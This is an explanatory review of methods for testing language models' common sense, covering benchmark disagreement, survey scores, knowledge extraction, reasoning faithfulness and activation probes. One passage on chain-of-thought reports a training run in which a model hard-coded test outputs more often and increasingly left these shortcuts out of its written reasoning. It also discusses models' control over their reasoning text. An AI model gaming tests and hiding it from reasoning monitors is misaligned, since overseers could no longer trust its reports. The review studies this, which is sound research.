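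The same team also showed people the whole question and asked for the best answer, and the majority matched the answer key in over 87% of cases. The apparent error rate therefore depends partly on how researchers ask. Averages of five ratings are also unreliable. If the one person who gave "relieved" a 2 had given it a 5, it would have tied with "proud". Still, when Palta and colleagues read the mismatched questions, they found something wrong with nearly all of them, most often ambiguity or an answer that didn't fit the question. GPT-4's answers matched the key on only 54% to 59% of these questions, compared with about 90% of the others.

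People disagree about whether even very simple sentences are plausible. In *A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning*, Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues (2024) had online workers judge 2,000 sentences such as "He drinks milk" and "He drinks apple" as plausible or implausible, with five workers per sentence. The workers were unanimous on 1,249 sentences, had one dissenter on 497 and split three to two on 254. In samples of 100 sentences from each group, ChatGPT matched the majority on 95%, 90% and 70% respectively.

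The divisive sentences may be harder for ChatGPT, but the majority verdict on them is also less reliable. If 60% of all people would call a sentence plausible, most members of a random panel of five will call it implausible about 32% of the time. Careless workers probably caused some of the disagreement about particular sentences, but it stayed at roughly the same level when Kejriwal and colleagues excluded workers who had labelled only a few sentences.

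A bigger panel would correct for carelessness, but some disagreements would remain. *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?* (2021) gives the example of whether someone who ate a burrito also ate a sandwich. People can disagree about this while knowing the same facts about burritos. A model trained on a test with many such items can learn which label people usually choose, and then outscore individual people, who are only reporting their own view. *A Dataset for Physical and Abstract Plausibility and Sources of Human Disagreement* (2024) therefore keeps the disagreement in its ratings rather than reducing them to a single label.

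### Replacing the key with a survey

Instead of an answer key, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting used a survey in which 2,046 people each judged 50 statements drawn at random from a collection of 4,407, so about 23 people rated each one. For each statement, respondents said whether they agreed with it and whether they thought most other people would. The team then asked 35 language models the same two questions about all 4,407 statements.

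The majority view of a statement is "agree" if at least half of its human raters agreed. A rater's consensus score, C, is the share of statements on which their own answer matches the majority view. Their awareness score, A, is the share on which they correctly predict that view, whatever they think themselves. Commonsensicality combines the two:

M = √(C × A).

The score is the geometric mean of consensus (agreeing with the majority) and awareness (correctly predicting what the majority thinks), so someone with 80% consensus and 90% awareness scores √(0.8 × 0.9), or about 85%. Awareness is included because of an idea from sociology that people can rely on shared knowledge in dealing with each other only if they know it is shared. In one example, 12 of 21 people agreed that "Eighty percent of success is showing up". Claude 3 Opus disagreed, which lowered its consensus score, but it predicted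 that most people would agree, which raised its awareness score.

Statements also get a score, which measures how widely people share them. If d is the fraction of people who agree with a statement, its consensus is

c = 2 × |d − 0.5|,

which is 0 for an even split and 1 when everyone agrees or everyone disagrees. Its awareness, a, is the fraction of people who predicted the majority view correctly, and its commonsensicality is √(c × a). For "Experience is imperative to run a country", 19 of 22 people agreed and 21 expected others to. That gives c = 0.73, a = 0.95 and a score of 0.83.

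To get comparable figures from a model, the team treated its probability of answering "yes" as the share of an imaginary population that would say yes. GPT-3.5 had a 95% probability of agreeing with the statement about experience, but only a 40% probability of answering that most people would agree. The statement's score for this imaginary population is therefore √(0.9 × 0.4), or 0.60.

### How the models scored

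The median person scored 79.4%, and 25 of the 35 models fell below the human median. The table shows a selection.

| Model | Released | Consensus (%) | Awareness (%) | Commonsensicality (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixtral 8x22B | April 2024 | 80.7 | 84.0 | 82.3 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 78.0 | 83.3 | 80.6 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | October 2022 | 79.9 | 80.9 | 80.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 71.9 | 79.6 | 75.7 |
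| Claude 3 Opus | March 2024 | 73.4 | 77.4 | 75.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | July 2023 | 48.5 | 44.5 | 46.5 |

The best model, Mixtral 8x22B, scored higher than 64.5% of the people. Within families, larger models generally did better, gaining about 8.6 points for each tenfold increase in size. Across 24 models, Nguyen and colleagues found no significant correlation between these scores and general ability as measured by ratings on LMArena, a site where users vote for the better of two models' answers. GPT-5 had the highest LMArena rating of the 24 but scored below the median person on commonsense.

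GPT-5's awareness was almost eight points higher than its consensus, so it often predicted the majority view correctly but gave a different answer itself. A low commonsensicality score can therefore reflect disagreement with the majority as well as a lack of knowledge. GPT-5 is the only model in the study released after June 2024, so the ranking is a poor guide to the systems of late 2026.

The models also did badly at reproducing which statements people share most widely. Their statement scores correlated with the human ones at 0.43 at best, while the scores from two random halves of the human sample correlated at 0.60. The real gap is probably wider, because each half had only about 11 ratings per statement, whereas the team compared the models with less noisy scores from the full sample of about 23. Newer models were not reliably better, as GPT-4o reached only 0.13 while the older GPT-3.5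 reached 0.33.

Many models answer with probabilities close to 0 or 1, even on statements that split people evenly. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that the later stages of training cause this, because they reward a single preferred answer. The probability of "yes" would then be a poor estimate of how many people agree, though a model's activations might still track the spread of human judgements better than its answers do.

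### Is the majority a good standard?

A majority can be very small. If two of the 12 people who agreed with the statement about showing up had changed their minds, the correct answer would have flipped, and every model marked right would have been marked wrong, and vice versa. People have a small advantage over the models because their own votes help decide the majority. When the team let each model vote too, scores rose by one or two points and the ranking hardly changed. Only one more model, an earlier version of GPT-4 Turbo, passed the human median of 79.4%.

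The choice of raters matters more. They all came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour platform, in September 2022, and nearly all lived in the United States. Half were Democrats and a quarter were Republicans. The survey didn't specify who "most other people" were, so a rater could have been thinking of neighbours, Americans or everyone alive.

The choice of statements is an even bigger problem. The collection includes 709 aphorisms and 668 statements from political campaign emails, together 31% of the total. One is "We should sign up for the mailing list," which a person could disagree with without lacking common sense. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that the results depend on the mix of statements. Almost all the models score significantly higher when only factual or physical statements count.

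A useful baseline would be a model that answers yes to every statement. Its consensus and awareness would both equal the share of statements that most people accept, which could be high in a collection full of truisms and proverbs. Without that baseline, it is hard to tell how much of a score such as Flan-T5-XXL's comes from judging the statements rather than from a tendency to answer yes.

The survey is therefore good evidence that people differ about what is obvious and that models don't reproduce the pattern of those differences. It is much weaker evidence that most models have less common sense than the typical person.

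### Physical facts and social norms

People agree more about facts than about opinions. In the survey, factual statements scored 9.4 points higher on average, and statements about the physical world scored higher than social ones. This is unsurprising, since everyone who handles glass or ice has much the same evidence.

For physical facts, though, majority opinion is only evidence of the truth, and it is sometimes wrong. Many people expect a heavy ball to fall much faster than a light one of the same size, but anyone who drops the two together can see that they land at almost the same time. A model that gets this right would lose points if it were scored against raters who got it wrong. *TruthfulQA* (2021), a test built around common false beliefs, instead labels answers true or false regardless of how many people believe them. Its labels are still open to dispute, though. A person who checked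 them chose differently on 7% of the questions, and the paper warns that very small differences between models' scores could come from the labels.

An experiment can't settle every dispute about physical things, because some disputes are about what words mean. Whether "He drinks apple" is plausible depends on whether "apple" can mean apple juice. Researchers can avoid many such cases by describing the situation more fully.

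Jumping a queue is rude in a particular place largely because people there treat it as rude. Asking people, rather than measuring the queue, is therefore the right way to check a social norm like this, provided that researchers ask the right people. Surveys can't settle moral and political claims in the same way. A survey can show that most Americans consider a vaccine mandate tolerable, but not whether it is tolerable, and a model's answer that it is intolerable would not be a factual mistake.

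The question "Would most people agree?" has a factual answer if the population is specified, even when the statement is an opinion. Researchers can therefore verify a model's knowledge of people's norms and values without deciding whether those values are right. Asking a model only whether it agrees would mix that knowledge with the model's own stance.

### A majority of which people?

Naming a country may not be specific enough, because commonsense beliefs can differ between its regions. In *Common to Whom?*, Madhusudan, More and colleagues (2026) put 611 open questions about everyday life to five people in each of five regions of India. They accepted a regional answer when at least four of the five people gave equivalent replies. All five regions had an accepted answer for 132 questions, but the regions agreed on only 52 of these (39.4%). For example, the most common gift for new parents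 was jewellery in the North, bangles in the South, clothes in the East and West, and jewellery with sweets in the Central region.

The 39.4% figure is rough because five people are too few to represent a region and the matching was strict. For example, "silk" and "silk and cotton" counted as different answers to a question about fabrics for celebrations. But some differences are clearly real. When asked about harvest festival games, people in the South named jallikattu, in which participants try to hold on to a running bull, while people in the Central region named kite flying. Agreement was highest on traffic and lowest on festivals, as one would expect if national rules make habits more uniform.

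Madhusudan and colleagues also tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are newer than any in the survey by Nguyen and colleagues. When the question named a region, 13% to 21% of the models' answers fully matched the regional answer, 61% to 75% were partly right, and 11% to 18% were wrong. The full-match rate understates how well the models did, because an answer could lose half its credit for including extra details.

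In 79 multiple-choice questions that named no region, each option was the answer of one or more Indian regions. All eight models chose answers from the North and Central regions more often than an even spread would predict, and answers from the East and West less often. They treated some regions' customs as the default for India, and a test with a single national answer key could easily have marked those answers as correct.

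Most early tests had a similar bias on a larger scale. *LLMs as Cultural Archives* (2026) describes them as mostly English and often Western in outlook, and points to newer tests for eleven Indonesian provinces and for Arab culture. The broadest is *Global PIQA* (2025), which more than 350 researchers from over 65 countries wrote by hand in 141 language varieties. In one part, more than half the items mention local foods, customs or traditions. The other part contains questions that depend less on culture, translated into 131 varieties to let researchers compare a model's performance on the same question across languages.

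Native speakers checked every item in both parts. That should catch bad translations and customs that outsiders have misunderstood, but people who speak the same language can live in places with different customs. For an item about wedding food or gifts, the answer key would also need to record where its checkers live.

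## Can a model write out the commonsense knowledge it has and uses?

Researchers can try to inspect a language model's commonsense knowledge by having the model write it out. Some have prompted models for large numbers of general statements, which people or a second model then check. Others have asked a model what it relied on for one answer. Cyc's staff could find both the system's general knowledge and the basis for an answer by printing rules from the store, but a language model has no such rules to print. It generates each statement one token at a time, like any other text, so what it writes about glass may not match whatever leads it to predict that a dropped glass will break.

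### Filling in the blank

The first large attempt was LAMA, a test from *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni, Rocktäschel and colleagues, 2019). Most of it covers encyclopedic facts, such as where Dante was born, but 11,458 of its facts are commonsense ones from ConceptNet. For each of these, the researchers took an English sentence that expresses the fact, hid one word and had the model rank about 21,000 candidates for the gap. They counted the model as knowing the fact if it ranked the hidden word first.

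BERT-large, the best of the six models, ranked the correct word first for 19.2% of the ConceptNet facts. Always giving the most frequent answer for each type of link would have scored 4.8%. For "Ravens can ...", BERT-large put "fly" first with a probability of about 22%, ahead of "fight", "kill", "die" and "hunt".

Many of the answers counted as misses were reasonable. For "A pond is for ...", the hidden word was "fish" and the model's first guess was "swimming". For "Typing requires ...", the hidden word was "speed" and the model guessed "patience". For "Birds have ...", the model ranked "wings" and "nests" above the expected "feathers", and ranked "died" next, which is grammatical but doesn't name something birds have. The method also accepts only one-token answers, so it can't elicit a statement as long as "someone carrying groceries out of a shop has normally paid for them".

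Petroni and colleagues argue that LAMA scores are a lower bound on what a model knows, since a different wording might have brought out an answer that theirs missed. This holds if every correct answer reflects knowledge, but they concede that BERT may simply have learned which words tend to occur together.

*Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models* (2019) tests this by altering LAMA's sentences in two ways. It negates sentences, so that "Birds can ..." becomes "Birds cannot ...", and it adds a misleading word before sentences that BERT-large had completed correctly, as in "Talk? Birds can ...". The paper's subtitle, *Birds Can Talk, But Cannot Fly*, gives examples of the resulting errors. If a model completes both "Birds can" and "Birds cannot" with "fly", its correct answer to the first is poor evidence that it encodes anything about what birds can do. So a LAMA score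 can overstate a model's knowledge as well as understate it.

Yes-or-no questions avoid the one-word limit but introduce a bias. *Unpacking Large Language Models with Conceptual Consistency* reports that the smaller versions of OPT, a family of open models from Meta, tended to answer yes to any question. On a list of only true statements, they could outscore larger models that knew more. To correct for this, the test included an equal number of false statements and put each question in several wordings.

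BERT and OPT are old, weak models, and current assistants handle the word "cannot" correctly. But extracting a model's knowledge by prompting still requires choosing a prompt, and a statement that the model produces only under some wordings may not belong in a list of the model's knowledge.

### Millions of statements from one model

Larger models can write whole statements, which makes a much longer list possible. In *Symbolic Knowledge Distillation*, West, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021) had OpenAI's GPT-3 write its own version of ATOMIC, the collection of inferences about everyday events. They showed GPT-3 ten numbered events, such as "X looks at flowers", and let it continue the list. Repeating this with different examples produced 165,000 events. For each event, they then had GPT-3 write ten inferences of each of seven kinds, including what X needed beforehand, what X wants next and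 what might prevent the event. For example, GPT-3 wrote that someone who starts running gets in shape, and that forgetting the lyrics might prevent X from singing a song.

The team made about 11.5 million requests in total. Removing duplicates and fragments left 6.46 million statements. Online workers judged a sample of 3,000, with three workers per statement, and accepted 78.5%. They accepted 86.8% of a sample from a 2020 version of ATOMIC written by people.

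To improve the list, West and colleagues had people judge 10,000 of the statements. They used most of these judgments to train a second network, the "critic", to predict which statements people would accept. They could then discard as many of the lowest-scoring statements as they liked. The table shows the results, with the last column estimated by multiplying the other two.

| Collection | Statements | Accepted by people | Acceptable statements (estimate) |
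|---|---|---|---|
| ATOMIC, written by people | 0.6 million | 86.8% | 0.5 million |
| GPT-3, unfiltered | 6.5 million | 78.5% | 5.1 million |
| GPT-3, light filter | 5.1 million | 88.4% | 4.5 million |
| GPT-3, strict filter | 2.5 million | 96.4% | 2.4 million |

This worked very well as a way of building a commonsense store. The strictly filtered list is four times as long as the human one and more accurate. The team estimates that generating the full list cost about $6,000, compared with about $40,000 for the human one. The strict filter throws out more than half of the acceptable statements along with the bad ones, but generating more is cheap.

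The filtered list is much less satisfactory as a way of inspecting GPT-3, because the critic is meant to remove the errors an inspector needs to see. The list records what GPT-3 can write that people will also accept. West and colleagues then trained GPT-2 XL, a model about a hundredth of GPT-3's size, on the strictly filtered list and had both models generate inferences about new events. People accepted 87.5% of the small model's inferences and 73.3% of GPT-3's. When they trained the small model on the unfiltered list instead, people accepted 78.4%, so the filter accounts for about nine of the 14 points between the two models. The team suggests that the small model did better than GPT-3 even without the filter because writing the statements out and training on them had weeded out some of GPT-3's mistakes, and possibly because the small model dealt with only one area of common sense.

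The unfiltered list reflects GPT-3 more directly, but its errors are hard to interpret. One rejected statement says, in effect, "X cannot find his shirt, and as a result X is wearing a shirt". GPT-3 surely did not encode a general rule that losing a shirt leads to wearing it. The sampling method picks words partly at random, so it can produce a statement that the model would rarely repeat and might label false if asked about it directly. Other statements were rejected because the event was odd, such as a person having a fire in the bath. To find out which errors are stable, researchers would have to ask the model about each statement in several wordings and check whether it consistently labels the statement true.

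The list is also incomplete. All seven kinds of inference concern people and events. None covers what floats, what melts or how long a haircut takes, and West and colleagues leave physical and temporal knowledge to future work. A longer list of prompts would help, but everyday situations combine without limit. A model can write that people need shoes to go jogging without ever being prompted about jogging on a beach, on a treadmill or after losing one shoe. A statement may be missing from the list only because nobody prompted for it.

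### Using a second model as the checker

People can't read 6.46 million statements, so anyone verifying such a list has to automate most of the work. The critic was trained for a single format, but the model in *Vera* is a more general checker that scores commonsense statements from 0 to 1. It outperformed earlier systems at filtering statements written by language models, and it also detected commonsense errors in the output of such models.

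Vera's scores are well calibrated, meaning they match how often the statements are correct. If Vera gives 1,000 statements a score of about 0.9, roughly 900 of them should be right. This makes the scores useful for estimating the quality of a long list, but less useful for checking a single statement, which could be one of the roughly 100 that are wrong.

Vera also has a limited range. Its developers did not design it for text about fictional worlds, or train or test it on moral judgements. It handles one sentence at a time. They leave for later work statements that hold by default but fail in special circumstances, as most commonsense rules do. For example, Vera would give "People can see each other's noses" the same score whether or not the lights are on.

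Any automatic checker may share mistakes with the model it tests. Vera is itself a trained network, and nobody can read the reasons for its scores. If both Vera and the model have learned the same popular mistake, such as the belief that heavy balls fall much faster than light ones, Vera will pass it. People can guard against this with spot checks, which work best when they include statements with high scores, since a shared mistake would be among those.

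### Can a model name the knowledge an answer needs?

A list of general statements doesn't show which of them, if any, the model uses to answer a given question. The simplest way to find out is to ask the model. In *ChatGPT is a Knowledgeable but Inexperienced Solver*, Bian, Han and colleagues (2023) took 20 questions from each of 11 commonsense tests and asked the ChatGPT of early 2023 what knowledge was necessary to answer each one. The replies contained 855 items, about four per question. Human judges marked each item as necessary or not and added any necessary knowledge that was missing.

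One question, from PIQA, asks how to make an outdoor pillow. The choice is between blowing into a tin can and blowing into a trash bag, and tying either with a rubber band. ChatGPT listed five things:

- an understanding of what an outdoor pillow is
- knowledge of how to make one
- familiarity with the materials
- an understanding of how to inflate a container
- knowledge of how to tie a rubber band

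The judges accepted the first and third items. They added that tin cans are hard while trash bags are soft, and that people prefer soft pillows. So two of ChatGPT's five items were necessary (40% precision), and it had supplied two of the four items the judges thought necessary (50% recall). Across all the tests, precision averaged 56% and recall 84%, which means ChatGPT usually included the necessary knowledge but also added much that was unnecessary.

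The recall figure is probably too high. ChatGPT listed topics that might be relevant, such as "familiarity with the materials," but a topic can't be true or false. It left out the two claims that decide between the can and the bag, which the judges added and which someone could check.

Bian and colleagues therefore followed up each item with a question such as "Do you have an understanding of what an outdoor pillow is?" and judged the 775 resulting descriptions. On average, 83% were accurate, but only 55% of those for Social IQa were. The pillow example shows a weakness in this scoring too. ChatGPT replied that an inflated trash bag might make a cushion but was unlikely to be durable or comfortable. The judges marked this as wrong because it contradicts the answer key, even though most people who had tried such a cushion would probably agree with ChatGPT.

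Accurate descriptions did not reliably go with correct answers. On MC-TACO, a test about time, 86% of the descriptions were accurate, but ChatGPT answered only 52% of the questions correctly. Across the 11 tests, the correlation between the accuracy of the descriptions and that of the answers was 0.40, which is too weak to distinguish from chance with so few data points. On OpenBookQA, the descriptions were accurate for every question ChatGPT got wrong, but for only 85% of those it got right.

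The team then put the descriptions before the questions and asked ChatGPT again. If it had failed because the right knowledge wasn't in the prompt, this should have helped. ChatGPT corrected 28 of its 99 wrong answers but changed 24 of its 121 right answers to wrong ones, a net gain of four correct answers in 220. Some of these changes may be noise, since ChatGPT can give different answers to the same question.

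Supplying explanations that people had written worked better but did not always lead to the right answer. One question was what would *not* be true of a basketball that had a hole in it but kept its general shape. The options included "punctured", "round" and "full of air". Given the hint that air can't stay in an object with a hole, ChatGPT still chose "punctured". Its explanation, that a basketball with a hole is punctured and air can escape from it, is true but supports the answer "full of air".

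The models of late 2026 are far stronger than that version of ChatGPT and would probably get the basketball example right. The study is still instructive because it measured whether the model could name the knowledge that judges decided a person would need to reason to the answer. A model could match the judges' list perfectly and still have picked the trash bag because "trash bag" goes more naturally with "blow into" than "tin can" does. Naming the right knowledge shows that the model has it in some usable form, but not that the knowledge played any part in the choice.

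### Predicting an answer from background knowledge

Another approach is to ask the model directly about the surrounding facts instead of relying on its account of itself. A model that answers questions about mountains and trees well should also do well on a question about whether peaks rise above the tree line. *Unpacking Large Language Models with Conceptual Consistency* bases a measure on this idea, with main questions from CommonsenseQA and background facts from ConceptNet.

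The procedure finds the ConceptNet terms that appear in a question and its answer options, collects every link that joins two of them, and turns each link into a yes-or-no question. The link (book, used for, school) becomes "Are book used for school?", grammar included. For each true link it also makes a false one by swapping in a common word that ConceptNet does not connect in that way. The model's background score for the question is

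B = ½ × (share of true links it affirms + share of false links it rejects).

The final step is to predict that the model will answer the main question correctly whenever B is above a threshold, and to check how often this prediction holds as the threshold varies. A model has high "conceptual consistency" if its successes can be predicted this way.

The background scores were only somewhat predictive. Consistency generally rose with model size in the three families tested, up to 66 billion weights, though the two largest OPT models were equally consistent.

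Part of that rise may come from the measure. The paper uses average precision, which for a random predictor is about equal to the share of questions the model gets right. In the work on GPT-3's statements, for example, people accepted 78.5% of the statements, and a critic that guessed at random had an average precision of 79.3%. Larger models answer more of the main questions correctly, so their consistency would go up even if their background scores predicted nothing. This would explain why larger models were much more consistent on links about causes, even though models of every size knew roughly the same amount about these links. Reporting how far each model beats a random predictor would separate the two effects.

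The background facts also need not support the answer. The paper deliberately includes any fact that shares concepts with the question, such as "trees grow on mountains", as well as facts from which the answer follows. Its purpose was to let people predict where a model will succeed, much as we trust a gardener on roses after hearing them talk sensibly about soil. A loose connection is enough for that, but it would not show that the model used the background facts. The model could do well on both the question and the background facts simply because its training text contained a lot about mountains.

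### Does written reasoning reflect the computation?

Current models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before giving a final answer. This reasoning is better evidence of what the model used than an explanation requested afterwards, which cannot have influenced the answer. The model computes each token from the text before it, including the reasoning it has already written. If that reasoning contains the sentence "trash bags are soft", the model can use it when choosing between the bag and the can.

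But the text records only part of how the model reaches an answer. For each token, the model also carries out a long computation over its activations, and nothing ensures that the text includes all of it. The model could base its answer on a consideration it never writes down, or write a sentence that has no effect on the answer. To measure how often this happens, researchers need evidence of what the model did besides its own account.

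Training runs sometimes provide such evidence, because models learn shortcuts that score well without doing the task as intended. For example, a model asked to write a program might hard-code the outputs needed to pass the tests. The shortcut is visible in the program, so researchers can check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning too, so the model could lose reward for discussing a shortcut as well as for taking one. As a result, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning over the course of training, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The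 share of shortcuts that the model took but did not mention rose from 11.2% at the beginning of training to 36.4% at the end.

The model was taking more shortcuts and hiding them, so anyone who read only its reasoning would have concluded that it was taking fewer. The penalty very likely caused this, because in a comparable run without it, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before.

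This was a small run that did not feed into any released model, and it concerned shortcuts rather than common sense, so the percentages won't carry over to everyday questions. Early in training, the model mentioned almost nine in ten of its shortcuts, which is fairly encouraging because it makes the model's reasoning good, though incomplete, evidence. But it is worrying that training changed this so easily, since a user sees only the finished text and usually can't know what pressures shaped it.

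Models also differ in how much control they have over their reasoning text. In *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, Cheng (2026) notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher than any current model on CoTControl, a test of this ability. Cheng adds that nobody could have known this when the model was released, because the test did not yet exist. An innocent-looking chain of thought is weaker evidence when a model has high control, since the model could have kept something out of it, though high control doesn't show that it did.

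The kind of check that Google made is much harder for commonsense questions. Researchers can tell a program with a hard-coded answer from one that computes it, but a commonsense answer looks the same however the model reached it. They can edit the model's written reasoning and see whether the answer changes to match, which tests whether the answer depends on that text. To find out what else it depends on, they have to trace the model's computation.

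### What a user can check

Users can check commonsense claims that a model writes out without access to the model's weights. For example, if a user asks whether a full glass bottle of water will survive a night in the freezer, an assistant might reply that it will probably crack because water expands when it freezes. The user can check that reason in a textbook, or by marking the water level in a plastic tub before freezing it. Users can check most of what a model states about the physical world in similar ways, as long as it is a definite claim rather than a topic such as "knowledge of freezing". To check a claim about manners or customs, the user has to decide whose customs are in question and use a survey.

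If a model says that a glass bottle of water will crack in the freezer because water expands as it freezes, a user can check that both the prediction and the reason are true, but can't tell from the text whether the model used that reason to make the prediction. The model may have predicted the crack from what it encodes about ice. It may instead have learned from many kitchen tips that glass bottles break in freezers, and then added the expansion of water because people usually write that next.

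Further questions can help test the assistant's explanation. Olive oil shrinks as it sets, so the stated reason doesn't apply to a bottle of oil. If the assistant gives the same warning about the oil, the expansion of water probably didn't decide its first answer. If it says the oil should be fine, its explanation is more plausible, though that answer may just come from text about freezing olive oil in its training data.

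## Can commonsense judgements be read from a model's activations?

While a model processes a sentence about a glass bottle in a freezer, it computes thousands of numbers, called activations, for every word. Researchers who have the model's weights can record these activations and use them to try to work out whether the model treats the event as ordinary, odd or impossible. This doesn't rely on the model's own account of its reasons. Outsiders can't do it with most commercial systems, so nearly all published experiments use open models, which tend to be smaller and older than the leading ones.

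### Probes and difference vectors

Activations carry no labels. Researchers therefore start with sentences whose plausibility they already know and look for a pattern in the activations that separates the plausible ones from the rest. One tool for this is a probe, which usually takes the form

ŷ = σ(w · h + b).

Here h is the list of activations at one layer and word position, and w is a list of weights of the same length. The product w · h multiplies each activation by its weight and adds up the results, b is a constant added to that sum, and σ converts the total to a score between 0 and 1. Training adjusts w and b, but not the language model, until the score is close to 1 for, say, possible events and close to 0 for impossible ones. Researchers then check the probe's scores on sentences outside its training set.

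A difference vector does a similar job without training a classifier. Researchers take n pairs of sentences, each with a plausible and an implausible member, and record the activations r⁺ and r⁻ for the two. They subtract one from the other and average the results over all the pairs:

v = (1/n) Σ (r⁺_i − r⁻_i).

To classify a new pair, the method projects each sentence's activations x onto the vector v by computing x · v. It labels the sentence with the larger result as more plausible.

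Suppose a model had only two activations per word. For chilling a drink with ice they are (4, 1), and for chilling it with fire (1, 1), so the difference is (3, 0). For baking a cake in an oven they are (2, 5), and in a freezer (1, 3), so the difference is (1, 2). The average of the two differences is v = (2, 1). In a new pair, the activations are (3, 2) for cleaning a car and (1, 4) for cleaning a cloud. Weighted by v, the car scores 2 × 3 + 1 × 2 = 8 and the cloud 2 × 1 + 1 × 4 = 6, so the method correctly picks the car, although the second activation alone would have favoured the cloud.

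Averaging cancels out whatever is specific to one pair, such as the difference between ice and fire as substances, and keeps what the pairs have in common, which may be plausibility. But if the implausible sentences also tend to use rarer words, the average will include rarity too, so researchers need to test the vector on other kinds of sentences.

### Ice, snow, fire and yesterday

*Is This Just Fantasy?* (Lepori, Hu and colleagues, 2025) makes the most thorough use of difference vectors to study common sense. It sorts events into four categories. Chilling a drink with ice is probable, and chilling it with snow is improbable but possible. Chilling it with fire is impossible because it breaks a law of nature. Chilling it with yesterday is inconceivable, meaning the sentence makes a mistake so basic that nobody can ask whether the event is possible.

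The team used an existing set of sentences to build a separate vector for each pair of categories. According to an earlier estimate, sentences from all four categories are about equally common in ordinary text, so the vectors are unlikely to separate the categories by how rare their sentences are. The team took the activations from the full stop at the end of each sentence, where the model has processed all the words. To choose a layer, the team repeatedly built the vector from four-fifths of the sentence pairs and tested it on the remaining fifth.

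They then applied the finished vectors to three sets of sentences from other studies. The original impossible events broke laws of physics, but those in one of the new sets were biologically impossible, such as someone being about to be born with two wings. Another set, from Kauf and colleagues, included sentences such as one in which a laptop buys a teacher. The third set paired possible sentences with impossible ones that fit the topic better. In one pair, either a traveller or a microscope funds scientific research. Only the traveller could do this, but the microscope is more closely related to the topic. Michaelov and colleagues had found that models often gave the impossible sentence in such pairs a higher probability.

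The team tested 11 open models from the GPT-2, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 families, with up to 13 billion weights. They compared the vectors with three alternatives: sentence probability, random directions, and the directions along which activations for ordinary Wikipedia text vary most. In models with at least 2 billion weights, the vectors on average matched or beat all three alternatives for every pair of categories tested. Sentence probability worked for the teacher and the laptop but consistently failed for the traveller and the microscope, while the vectors worked reliably for both. This is good evidence that these models encode a distinction that their sentence probabilities obscure.

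In models with fewer than 2 billion weights, the results were mixed, and sentence probability did better than the vectors at separating probable events from inconceivable ones. Lepori and colleagues infer that no single direction in the small models covers both abstract nonsense (baking a cake inside a sigh) and nonsense in which lifeless things act (a laptop making a purchase). The exact threshold is less certain. Only five models were above it, and four of the six below it were GPT-2 models from 2019, so age and training data may partly explain the difference, along with size.

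The distinctions also appeared in a regular order. The vectors first separated inconceivable events from everything else, then probable events from impossible ones, then probable from improbable, and last improbable from impossible. The order was the same from small models to large ones, from early layers to late ones, and over the training of OLMo 2 7B. Young children also have trouble telling improbable events from impossible ones.

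### Cleaning a cloud

The four categories are the researchers' own labels, and people often disagree about borderline cases. Lepori and colleagues therefore tried to predict what share of people would call an event possible. They projected each sentence onto three of the vectors and fitted a simple statistical model to predict the share from the three resulting numbers. For each sentence, they fitted the model on all the others. They also made predictions from sentence probability in the same way. The table shows some of the predictions from Gemma 2 9B.

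| Event | Share of people who said "possible" | Predicted from the vectors | Predicted from sentence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning a car | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| Cleaning a road | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.62 |
| Cleaning a cloud | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.57 |
| Staying awake for five hours | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.59 |
| Staying awake for five days | 0.53 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Staying awake for five years | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.60 |

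Sentence probability barely distinguishes a car from a cloud, while the vectors come close to the human figures for both. The team picked these examples to illustrate the result, but the vectors also fit better overall. The vectors had the advantage of supplying three numbers per sentence instead of one. Random directions also supplied three and did worse, so the extra numbers alone don't explain the result.

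The cases about staying awake show that closely matching human answers does not make a prediction correct. Volunteers have stayed awake for as long as 11 days, so five days is possible, and nearly half the people asked were wrong. The prediction from the vectors is slightly closer to the truth than the human figure, although the team fitted it to human answers.

It is also unclear what each vector represents. The team compared the projections with people's ratings of the same sentences. The vector separating probable from improbable events closely followed ratings of how likely an event was. The vector separating impossible from inconceivable events followed ratings of how easily people could picture the scene. But the vector separating improbable from impossible events, which matters most for judging what can happen, correlated with ratings of likelihood, ease of picturing, grammar and whether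 the sentence made sense. Researchers can therefore use this vector to sort sentences, but they can't be sure that it represents possibility.

### Pushing along a plausibility direction

Lepori and colleagues offer some preliminary evidence that the models use these directions, which the results above don't show. They gave two small models 30 sentence openings and steered them by adding a vector, multiplied by five, to the activations while the model wrote the next words. Gemma 2 2B would normally continue "Someone fed the child with a" with "spoon" or "bottle of milk", but when steered towards the impossible, it wrote "new song", "video game" and "snake". Other attempts failed. For example, when steered towards the inconceivable, Llama 3.2 3B still wrote about people hitting a ball with a bat or a club.

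Across all the openings, steering made the text less probable under the original model, and the effect was largest for the push towards the inconceivable. This order was expected, but the team compared the steered text only with unsteered text. They also needed to compare it with text produced under a random push of the same size, which would probably make a model write improbable things too.

*How Language Models Conflate Logical Validity with Plausibility* (2025) provides stronger evidence. It reports that difference vectors for plausibility can control the plausibility judgements of Qwen2.5 32B, a larger model. A score for how well this steering worked was about 1 in late layers and near 0 in early ones. This shows that a direction affects the judgement, but late layers are close to the output, and in layer 50 the activations clustered by the answer the model was about to give. The vector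 there may represent the coming answer, "true" or "false", more than the plausibility of the event. If so, steering changes the model's answer without revealing how the model arrived at it.

### When the activations and the answer disagree

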